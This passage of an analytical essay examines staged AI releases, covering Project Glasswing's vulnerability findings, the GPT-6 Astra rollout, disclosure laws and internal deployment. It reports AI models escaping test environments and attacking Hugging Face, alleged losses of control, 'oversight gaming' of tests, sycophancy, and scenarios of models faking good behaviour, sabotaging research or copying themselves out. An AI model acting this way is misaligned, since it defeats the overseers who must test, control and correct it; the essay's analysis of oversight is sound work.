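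*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums during those nine months, focusing on places where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no clear cases of people sharing malicious code and only a few explicit plans for misuse.

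This was reassuring about amateurs, but much less so about skilled attackers. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe the governments and sophisticated criminal groups most able to misuse the model, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The quiet forums were also evidence only about the smaller models, because forum users could not yet download the largest one.

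OpenAI got more direct evidence by sharing models privately with research partners. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate fake news stories that GPT-2 had written as continuations of a real New York Times article. People found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75% of the time, similar to real articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so by this measure the final release added less danger than the one before it.

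Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and it quickly learned to produce text consistent with each ideology. The extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's detection research shows why a smaller model can be a misleading guide to a larger one. A simple detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time, but the largest model's only 74% of the time. Detectors trained on small models' text also did worse on text from large ones. OpenAI had allowed for this by publishing samples from all four models in May, which gave researchers six months to build detectors for the largest model before anyone could download it, probably the most practical head start in the staged release.

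By November, OpenAI had a better detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text. The test used equal numbers of human and machine texts, but real platforms would have far more human ones. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from the model and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones. A platform could use it to choose posts for closer inspection, but not to delete them automatically.

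Meanwhile, other people were building similar models. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

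The replications limited how long OpenAI could usefully wait, but its caution had some influence on other developers. The developers of GROVER, another text generator, also released their model in steps, and the company Hugging Face withheld some of its internal models. It is less clear whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found little misuse of the models it had released, and nobody knows what people would have done with the largest one if OpenAI had released it in February.

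Stability AI moved much faster with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. It offered the model to researchers on 10 August 2022 and published the weights on 22 August, after which it could not recall them. Researchers can find obvious faults in 12 days, but they can hardly complete a study like Cornell's, and websites have little time to prepare for the images.

### Claude Mythos and the head start for defenders

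The largest test of a limited release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had a comparable model. In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

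Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

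Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, the model found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower than discoveries. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which covers its other Claude models as well as Mythos but leaves out the flaws that partners found in their own products. On 2 November it stood as follows:

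| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The security firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws, so thousands of others that they had confirmed were still unreported, partly because nobody had time to report them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without this check, so some may be false alarms.

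Patrick Garrity, who studies vulnerabilities at the security company VulnCheck, considers the results a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Garrity took these numbers from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, while the figure of 629 comes from Anthropic's summary page. The two sources also differed in September, when VulnCheck found 202 fixes in the ledger and the summary page showed 421. The summary figure rose by about 208 in two months. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally and in large batches, so the ledger probably lags behind, and repairs have not stalled as badly as Garrity suggests.

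Even so, the 629 patches cover only about 12% of the flaws reported, partly because more than half of the reports went out after early September and the usual 90 days for a repair had not passed. But if all 629 patches were for the roughly 2,300 reports maintainers had received by then, they would still have fixed only about 27% of those.

Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and the six he confirmed were of low severity. He confirmed a far smaller share than the security firms, which confirmed 94% of findings, though one project can't establish the overall error rate. Curl's code may be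 unusually clean, or the firms may accept findings that a maintainer would reject. Anthropic says it counts a flaw as real even if the maintainer later decides it isn't worth fixing.

VulnCheck also knows of 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of those flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very dangerous. A successful head start would produce the same result, because defenders would have repaired the flaws before attackers could use them. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare the flaws with equally severe ones that other researchers found and check how quickly users installed the patches.

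The rise in duplicates is more worrying. The ledger listed two in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw first. If honest researchers are finding the same flaws independently, attackers may be too, and defenders gain no advantage from a flaw that is still waiting in a queue.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures without releasing the details. Anthropic's ledger partly answers the second objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the details, and reveals the details later so that anyone can check that Anthropic didn't change them in the meantime. This shows that a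 finding existed, but not that another model would have missed it. Mozilla's jump from one Claude model to the next suggests that Mythos was a real improvement, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

The number of people who can repair software seems to limit how quickly vulnerabilities get fixed. Mozilla has paid staff to work on its browser, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. A longer head start may help volunteers less than money or help writing patches would.

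### How long the head start lasted

A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos, which was in limited release, on the day Anthropic announced it, Bloomberg reported two weeks later. One member worked for an outside contractor, which helped the group get in, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a source who said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic began an investigation.

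There is no report that this group did any damage. But a head start depends on keeping everyone else out, and outsiders had access for about two weeks before the public heard of it. Each new organisation brings more employees and contractors, so adding 150 in June broadened the defence but also made the model harder to guard. Anthropic could still cut off an intruder, because the weights stayed on computers it controlled.

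A competitor also caught up sooner than Anthropic expected. In April, Anthropic estimated that another company would release a model with similar hacking abilities in six to 18 months. On 30 April, just over three weeks after the announcement, UK AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts, and Mythos in three. No model before Mythos had completed the exercise. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better.

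That did not mean attackers had caught up, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted one only to vetted defenders. But if open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, attackers could expect to download a similar model between August and November 2026. By then, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

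### What Anthropic did with the lessons

The Mythos release influenced what came next. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to offer a model like Mythos to everyone. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had made Fable 5's safeguards stricter than it wanted so that it could release the model without waiting for more precise ones.

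In August, Anthropic added a stage that controls what users receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background. A customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws or suggested patches, but cannot talk to the model or ask it to write an attack. Many more defenders can benefit without anyone having to trust each of them with the model itself. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the safety of this approach depends on customers scanning only code they own, as Anthropic intends.

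Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects find and patch flaws. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a check and sort through the findings themselves. Both are responses to the shortage of people that became clear in the first months. But as Garrity pointed out, the scanner moves the work of rejecting false alarms from Anthropic to the volunteer maintainers.

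### GPT-6 Astra's one-day stage

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for cybersecurity customers. Other paying users would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

Subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, who pay the most and are used to getting new models first, complained when they couldn't use GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that Altman apologised and said he hoped people would have it by the weekend. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that it was reaching Pro and Business customers the next day. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan began getting it within days of the launch.

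One day might be enough for a common fault to appear. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra misbehaved seriously about six times per 10,000 tasks. If the first organisations gave it 100,000 tasks on the first day and the rate held, there would be about 60 serious cases. Staff would still have to find them in the records, work out the cause, change the model or its safeguards and repeat the tests. OpenAI had needed two days to recognise that the GPT-4o update was sycophantic, even though hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

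Outside researchers need even longer. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the wider release began, AISI published its study of unauthorised supply-chain attacks that Astra carried out in simulations. AISI may have told OpenAI about the results earlier, but organisations deciding whether to give Astra access to their software could not read the study until weeks after they could buy the model.

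The first stage therefore probably taught OpenAI very little about the model's safety. OpenAI's safety overview for the launch doesn't list that stage among the protections. At the time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged uncertainty about how a new model behaves once released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. A longer stage might have reduced that uncertainty, but it would have kept the most profitable customers waiting. This outcome fits Qi's model of competing developers, which predicts a shorter limited stage when the reward for being first is large.

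OpenAI's limits on features were more substantial. After releasing Astra to other customers, it kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* adds that Plus subscribers could use Astra for longer tasks and programming, but not in ordinary chats. Free users did not get it. The last two limits may have more to do with the cost of running the model than with safety, but they still reduced how many people would encounter a fault.

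### Whether good testing makes stages unnecessary

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has followed AI companies' safety practices closely, doubts that stages add much to a well-managed release. He argues that most new models are only a little more capable than the ones people already have, so there is little need to make the increase more gradual. He also considers stages superfluous when a developer has tests that bring out a model's dangerous abilities, a safety margin in case the tests underestimate them, safeguards that resist attack, and monitoring that catches misuse.

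Stein-Perlman's own reply is that no company seemed to be doing all of this well, and that stages matter more when testing and safeguards are weak. Later evidence supports this. Evaluators have had only days to test some models, and AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025.

Stein-Perlman also expected staged release to become more important once a modest advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. GPT-6 Astra fits that description, though its advance was more than modest. It scored 100% on one hacking benchmark where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 5.5%, and it was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity.

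For such models, Stein-Perlman tentatively suggests that developers withhold fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding at first. Fine-tuning lets customers train the model further, which they can use to weaken its refusals. Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and it can make the model capable of things it couldn't do in a chat window. Alternatively, the developer could give these features first to trusted users, or to so few others that staff can watch them closely. This kind of stage prevents some of the most dangerous uses from the start, so it doesn't depend on someone happening to find a rare fault.

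The argument that good testing makes staged release unnecessary applies mainly to finding faults in the model and its safeguards, and less to giving defenders a head start. Even if Anthropic's tests and filters had been perfect, Mozilla would have had a reason to get Mythos early, because the 271 vulnerabilities it fixed were in Firefox and another developer's model could have found them.

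## Whether public scrutiny makes developers check more

A limited release keeps a model away from most attackers and most critics. Once the public can use it, journalists, researchers and competitors can look for faults and embarrass the developer if they find any. If the prospect of this scrutiny makes developers more careful, we would expect them to run extra tests and fix more faults before a public release, not just write longer reports.

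### How a release exposes a developer

Outsiders can test a released model, as users did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5. A developer that expects such tests has a reason to run them first. Anthropic put more staff on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, though perhaps more out of fear of attackers than of critics. Ordinary users see only the model's answers, so they put less pressure on a developer to find faults that don't show in conversation, such as a tendency to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test.

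A release can also create a legal duty to report on the model's risks. Safety staff know before launch that the company will have to describe its tests, which helps them argue for time to run those tests.

Failures can also drive away customers, damage a developer's reputation and lead to legal fees. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively while suppressing internal safety warnings. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. But these consequences come months or years after a launch, if at all, and a company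 may give them little weight when a competitor is about to release.

After criticism of its GPT-4o update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and widened its grounds for blocking a launch. This is the clearest case of criticism of a released model changing a developer's checks. The changes helped later versions, but the claim about scrutiny concerns the checks a developer makes before anyone complains.

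### What the law requires at release

Two American states and the European Union have rules that take effect when a developer releases a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The underlying EU rules have applied since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| What triggers the duty | Making a new or substantially modified frontier model available to a third party | The same | Placing a model on the EU market |
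| When the report is due | Before release or at the same time | The same | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report |
| Who reads it | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks |

*California SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as release, so a developer can let METR or Apollo evaluate a model without having to publish anything.

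Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can publish all of this in a system card. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This part of the law would not cover a chatbot that slowly makes some of its users' delusions worse.

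California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's reporting duties are nearly the same as California's, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate). For the smallest company subject to these penalties, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

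Neither state sets a standard for release or a minimum amount of testing. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework commits it to outside testing before every release, skipping the test breaks the law, but developers write their own frameworks and can commit to little.

The EU Code is closer to a release bar. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge that its systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public safety, health or society, are acceptable. According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must justify this judgement in detail to the AI Office and supply all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can then see whether a test measured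 what the company claims, which is impossible from a summary.

The interim report must contain the justification, but the test results can follow three weeks after the launch. The company still has to finish its risk assessment before release. Signing is voluntary. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

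There is no sign so far that these laws have given external evaluators more time. UK AISI had less time with Claude Opus 4.6, released after SB 53 took effect, than with Opus 4.5, released before it. Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra was also short, though it took place after EU enforcement began. These are too few releases to be conclusive, and the developers' own staff may have tested for longer. But a law that requires developers to describe their tests gives them no direct reason to test for longer.

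### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, describing it as its most capable model yet, but published no model card. Google and other companies had publicly agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report, including their safety tests, on every major public release more powerful than existing models. Google made similar public promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

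Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quoted two critics. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that companies unable to keep even basic promises were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

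OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have used cars to argue for the other side. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they wrote that society made cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. That is true of cars, but a car maker also has to meet safety standards before it sells a new model, whereas Google in 2025 was bound only by its own promises.

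Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. On 16 April, about three weeks after the launch, it published a six-page model card. Fortune reported that Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The model was still a "preview", and Google planned to publish a detailed technical report once the final version was available to everyone. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the same plan, with one technical report for each family of models.

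A longer report appeared about three months after people could first use the model, in an update that Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to 27 June. In August, British lawmakers still accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay, according to Fortune (2025).

The criticism may have led Google to publish the card sooner, but a week before Nolan and Kahn's article appeared, Google had already said a report was coming. There is also no evidence that the criticism led Google to run extra tests. If Google's account is right, it had finished the important tests before release, and the critics were asking it to publish results it already had. Transformer objected that without a card, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had done any safety tests. That is a good reason to insist on publication, even if publication doesn't change how much a company tests.

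### Corrections to the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on launch day, 3 September 2026, and revised its alignment sections on 9 September.

In one revision, OpenAI explained which of the alignment tests it had built after training the model. This matters because a model trained on situations much like those in a test may pass by having learned those situations, and could still misbehave in others. OpenAI also explained how its honeypot test, which presents a model with an easy but forbidden target, related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It added a warning that an absence of failures in these tests does not mean the model is reliable elsewhere.

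The other revision concerned metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored. OpenAI clarified that it had measured only what the model wrote in its reasoning. It explained that a model can think about its grader without acting on the thought, and that the more serious problem is "oversight gaming", in which the model acts in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI removed a chart to reduce confusion and added examples of both.

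On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly.

OpenAI doesn't credit any critic with these changes in its change log, so its own staff may have initiated them. Either way, publication gave OpenAI a reason to get the card right, and later readers had a more accurate account of the evidence. But most of OpenAI's paying customers were already getting Astra when the warnings appeared, and the revisions changed the description of the tests, not the model. The medical correction is a little different because someone must have found a mistake in the test itself, so checking continued after release, when it could no longer inform the launch decision.

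### How often companies keep their promises

OpenAI and Meta, like Google, have published late or published little. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the system card, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short and vague. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

Companies have kept other promises even when no rule required it. Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still giving their models to government testers in the United States and Britain.

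These examples can't show how often companies keep their promises, because journalists write about missing model cards and rarely about those published on time. A systematic study would list every promise and record, for each release, when the public first got access, when the model card appeared, and which of the promised tests the company had run. Anyone can look up the two dates, but researchers would mostly have to trust the company's own account of the tests. The study would therefore measure whether companies publish on time much better than whether they test carefully.

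A study of whether public scrutiny makes developers check more would also need to include releases from before the pledges, or from companies that made none. If a company publishes ten test results after signing a pledge, it may have run the same ten tests before signing and not published the results.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest changes to OpenAI's safety rules in 2026 followed an incident that did not involve a release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released", but other accounts consistently describe it as experimental and still in testing.

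OpenAI paused some of the work in which models could run code or reach the internet. The company then isolated its test systems more tightly and built monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In mid-August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI based the customer monitor it launched with GPT-6 Astra on the one it used internally.

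The incident fits one prediction of the scrutiny claim, that a developer will check less carefully where outsiders can't see. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine the test environment, and it turned out to be insecure. But OpenAI may have underestimated what the models could do, in which case outside scrutiny might have made no difference.

The effect of scrutiny is also hard to separate from the effect of the incident itself. A company whose models have just attacked another business has good reason to tighten its controls even if the public never finds out. Soon after the incident, OpenAI also concluded that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, for which its own rules already required stronger protection during development.

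Outside pressure probably had more influence on what OpenAI told people. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". ITPro reported that when OpenAI brought in four outside evaluators in November, it linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord.

This kind of scrutiny depends on someone revealing the incident. Reuters found that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed similar escapes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Hugging Face was bound to care about an attack on its own systems, but when a model escapes and does nothing noticeable, there is no victim to complain, even though the weakness in the developer's controls may be just as serious.

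California's law wouldn't necessarily have made the incident public. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but defines them mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The incident might have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely, but the individual report would still have been confidential.

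### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, started investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and sent both companies subpoenas in mid-October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

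Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials. The agency can sue a company for deceiving consumers, so a developer's safety claims matter as well as its conduct. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when the agents they use in cybersecurity tests hack somebody.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company told the public it tested experimental models under strict controls but ignored or missed signs that the models had escaped. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports more than 80 alleged losses of control during testing. The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely.

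OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. In The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he adds that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The controls that OpenAI introduced in August came before the subpoenas and the suit, so neither can explain them. Both may affect what developers do next, but it is hard to predict how. A company that risks a lawsuit for exaggerating its controls could improve them, or it could describe them more vaguely. Bonta's office says the count of 80 comes from OpenAI's own admissions. If only the companies that disclose incidents get sued, lawyers will advise against disclosure. A duty to report works against this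 by making silence risky too. The RAISE Act, for example, penalises a large developer that fails to report a critical incident within 72 hours.

### Better documents without better checks

Critics of disclosure rules worry that scrutiny rewards companies for good documents rather than good checks. The Google and Astra cases give this worry some support. In both, the known result was a new or clearer document about tests the company had mostly already run. A company can rewrite a page of a system card in an afternoon, while a realistic new test may take weeks to build, so a company under pressure will be tempted to rewrite the page first.

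Disclosing a problem can make a developer look worse. OpenAI reported in Astra's card that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave readers something to criticise. A developer that never ran the monitoring tests would have had no such result to report.

Supporters can reply that nobody can challenge a test without knowing how the company ran it. Until 9 September, readers of Astra's card could not easily tell which tests were new to the model, so they could not judge how much weight to give the good scores. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also gives some protection against a document that is merely well written. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If they remove sensitive details from a report, they must describe and justify the removal, and keep the full text for five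 years.

The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, so a company that tested too little but honestly believed the reassuring result probably wouldn't violate it. Someone has to examine the tests themselves to catch inadequate testing. Officials can do this with the raw examples that the EU Code requires, and evaluators working inside the company can do it too.

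### Releases labelled as previews

Google defended its late report partly on the grounds that the model was a "preview". If a full report is due only when the final version appears, a company can postpone it for as long as it likes by keeping the model in public preview, even though users face the same risks whatever the company calls it.

There is a reasonable case for requiring less reporting before a real preview. The EU Code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users and then gradually widening it. A developer that had to publish a complete report before letting in the first hundred testers might skip the limited stage and release to everyone at once. That argument doesn't apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had offered it to the public.

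California's law deals with this better than the voluntary promises did, because the duty depends on who gets access to the model and why, regardless of how the developer labels the release. A developer could claim that a public preview exists mainly to evaluate the model, which would exempt it, but that claim would be hard to defend if customers were paying to use the preview for their own work. It is also harder for a developer to claim that a model is not a frontier model, because the law defines the term by the computing power used in training, including the training of any earlier model on which the developer built.

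Whether a later version of a model needs its own report is more open to dispute. Bankston worried that one report per model family would leave out specialised versions, which can behave very differently from the original. SB 53 requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" version, and lets large developers set out in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. OpenAI expected its April 2025 GPT-4o update to have subtle effects, so it might not have counted that version as substantially modified, in which case the law might not have required a report.

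## What a delay achieves while the model is used inside the company

When a developer delays a model's release, its staff can usually keep using the model to write software, run experiments and work on the next model. The delay protects the public from the model's faults, but it may do nothing to limit the model's influence on later models. Some researchers think delaying only the release can make AI more dangerous overall.

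### How long staff have a model before the public does

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in March 2023, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before the public could.

Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before opening an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. This was Anthropic's first such review before an internal deployment. About 50 organisations got Mythos six weeks later, in the limited release of 7 April. The public had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, 105 days after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos.

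However, this gap is between one company and its own customers. From April, the public could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which nearly matched Mythos at hacking, though its safeguards kept most people from using that ability.

What staff can do with a model during the gap matters more than how long the gap lasts. GPT-4's gap was longer than Mythos's, but GPT-4 could do little AI research on its own. METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post that reports these figures, adds that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own count, up from less than 1% in February.

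If progress has doubled in speed, a 105-day wait now leaves the public as far behind as a 210-day wait would have before.

### Why delaying only the release could backfire

*Beware delaying public deployment* gives the fullest version of the argument, though it is openly tentative. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, published the essay in AI Futures Notes about four months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos.

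Companies use their newest models to build the next ones. If a model has picked up an aim its developers didn't intend and does most of the research, it could pass that aim on to its successor. By the time the company tests the successor for release, the successor may be able to fool the testers, and people may already depend on its advice. A safety standard applied only at release would then come too late to prevent these problems.

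The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, in which a model takes over all of a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a successor with the wrong goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to the successor, but the catastrophe doesn't come until 2030. This imagined sequence helps show where in the process a check would have to come, but it is not evidence that events will go this way.

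The second premise is that outsiders understand AI mainly through the models they can use. If the public model is well behind the internal one, voters and legislators will prepare for the wrong level of danger. Independent researchers can't study the newest model's faults or use it for their own safety work. A long delay also makes the eventual release a larger jump, which gives society less chance to adjust gradually.

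The third premise is that a company with a much better model than anyone else has an advantage over its competitors, and eventually perhaps over governments, and that releasing the model spreads that advantage.

According to the essay, refusing to release a model until it is safe is unlikely to work if the model is capable of taking over. Such a model might fake good behavior or outmaneuver the people trying to hold it back. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful, and if the company resisted, the model might escape or somebody might steal it.

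The essay concludes that developers shouldn't delay a release unless they also slow down development and internal deployment. It proposes that companies release models that can do nearly all AI research before using them for that research, which reverses the usual order.

Suppose a model is ready on 1 January, and researchers need four months with it to build its successor.

| What the company delays by two months | Public gets the model | Researchers start using it | Successor is ready |
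|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 January | 1 January | 1 May |
| Release only | 1 March | 1 January | 1 May |
| Release and research use | 1 March | 1 March | 1 July |
| Research use only | 1 January | 1 March | 1 July |

If the company delays only the release, the public has two months with the model before the successor exists, instead of four. If it delays only the research use, the public has six months. But researchers could start on the successor with older models, so it would probably be ready before July.

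The argument is weakest on how a release would make the internal research safer. Releasing a model doesn't change its aims, so it helps only if outsiders notice a problem and can make the company respond. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations, but few of them would ask a model to design its successor, the task where sabotage would occur. The public would probably learn how capable the model was without learning that it had the wrong goals. That might still build support for stricter rules, which seems the more realistic benefit.

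### Dangers that begin before release

METR argued in January 2025 that companies and evaluators paid too much attention to testing before release. Crash tests make sense for cars because a car mainly endangers people once customers drive it. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, in several ways:

- Criminals or a foreign government could steal its weights.
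- An employee could misuse it, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers have.
- The model could pursue goals of its own, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

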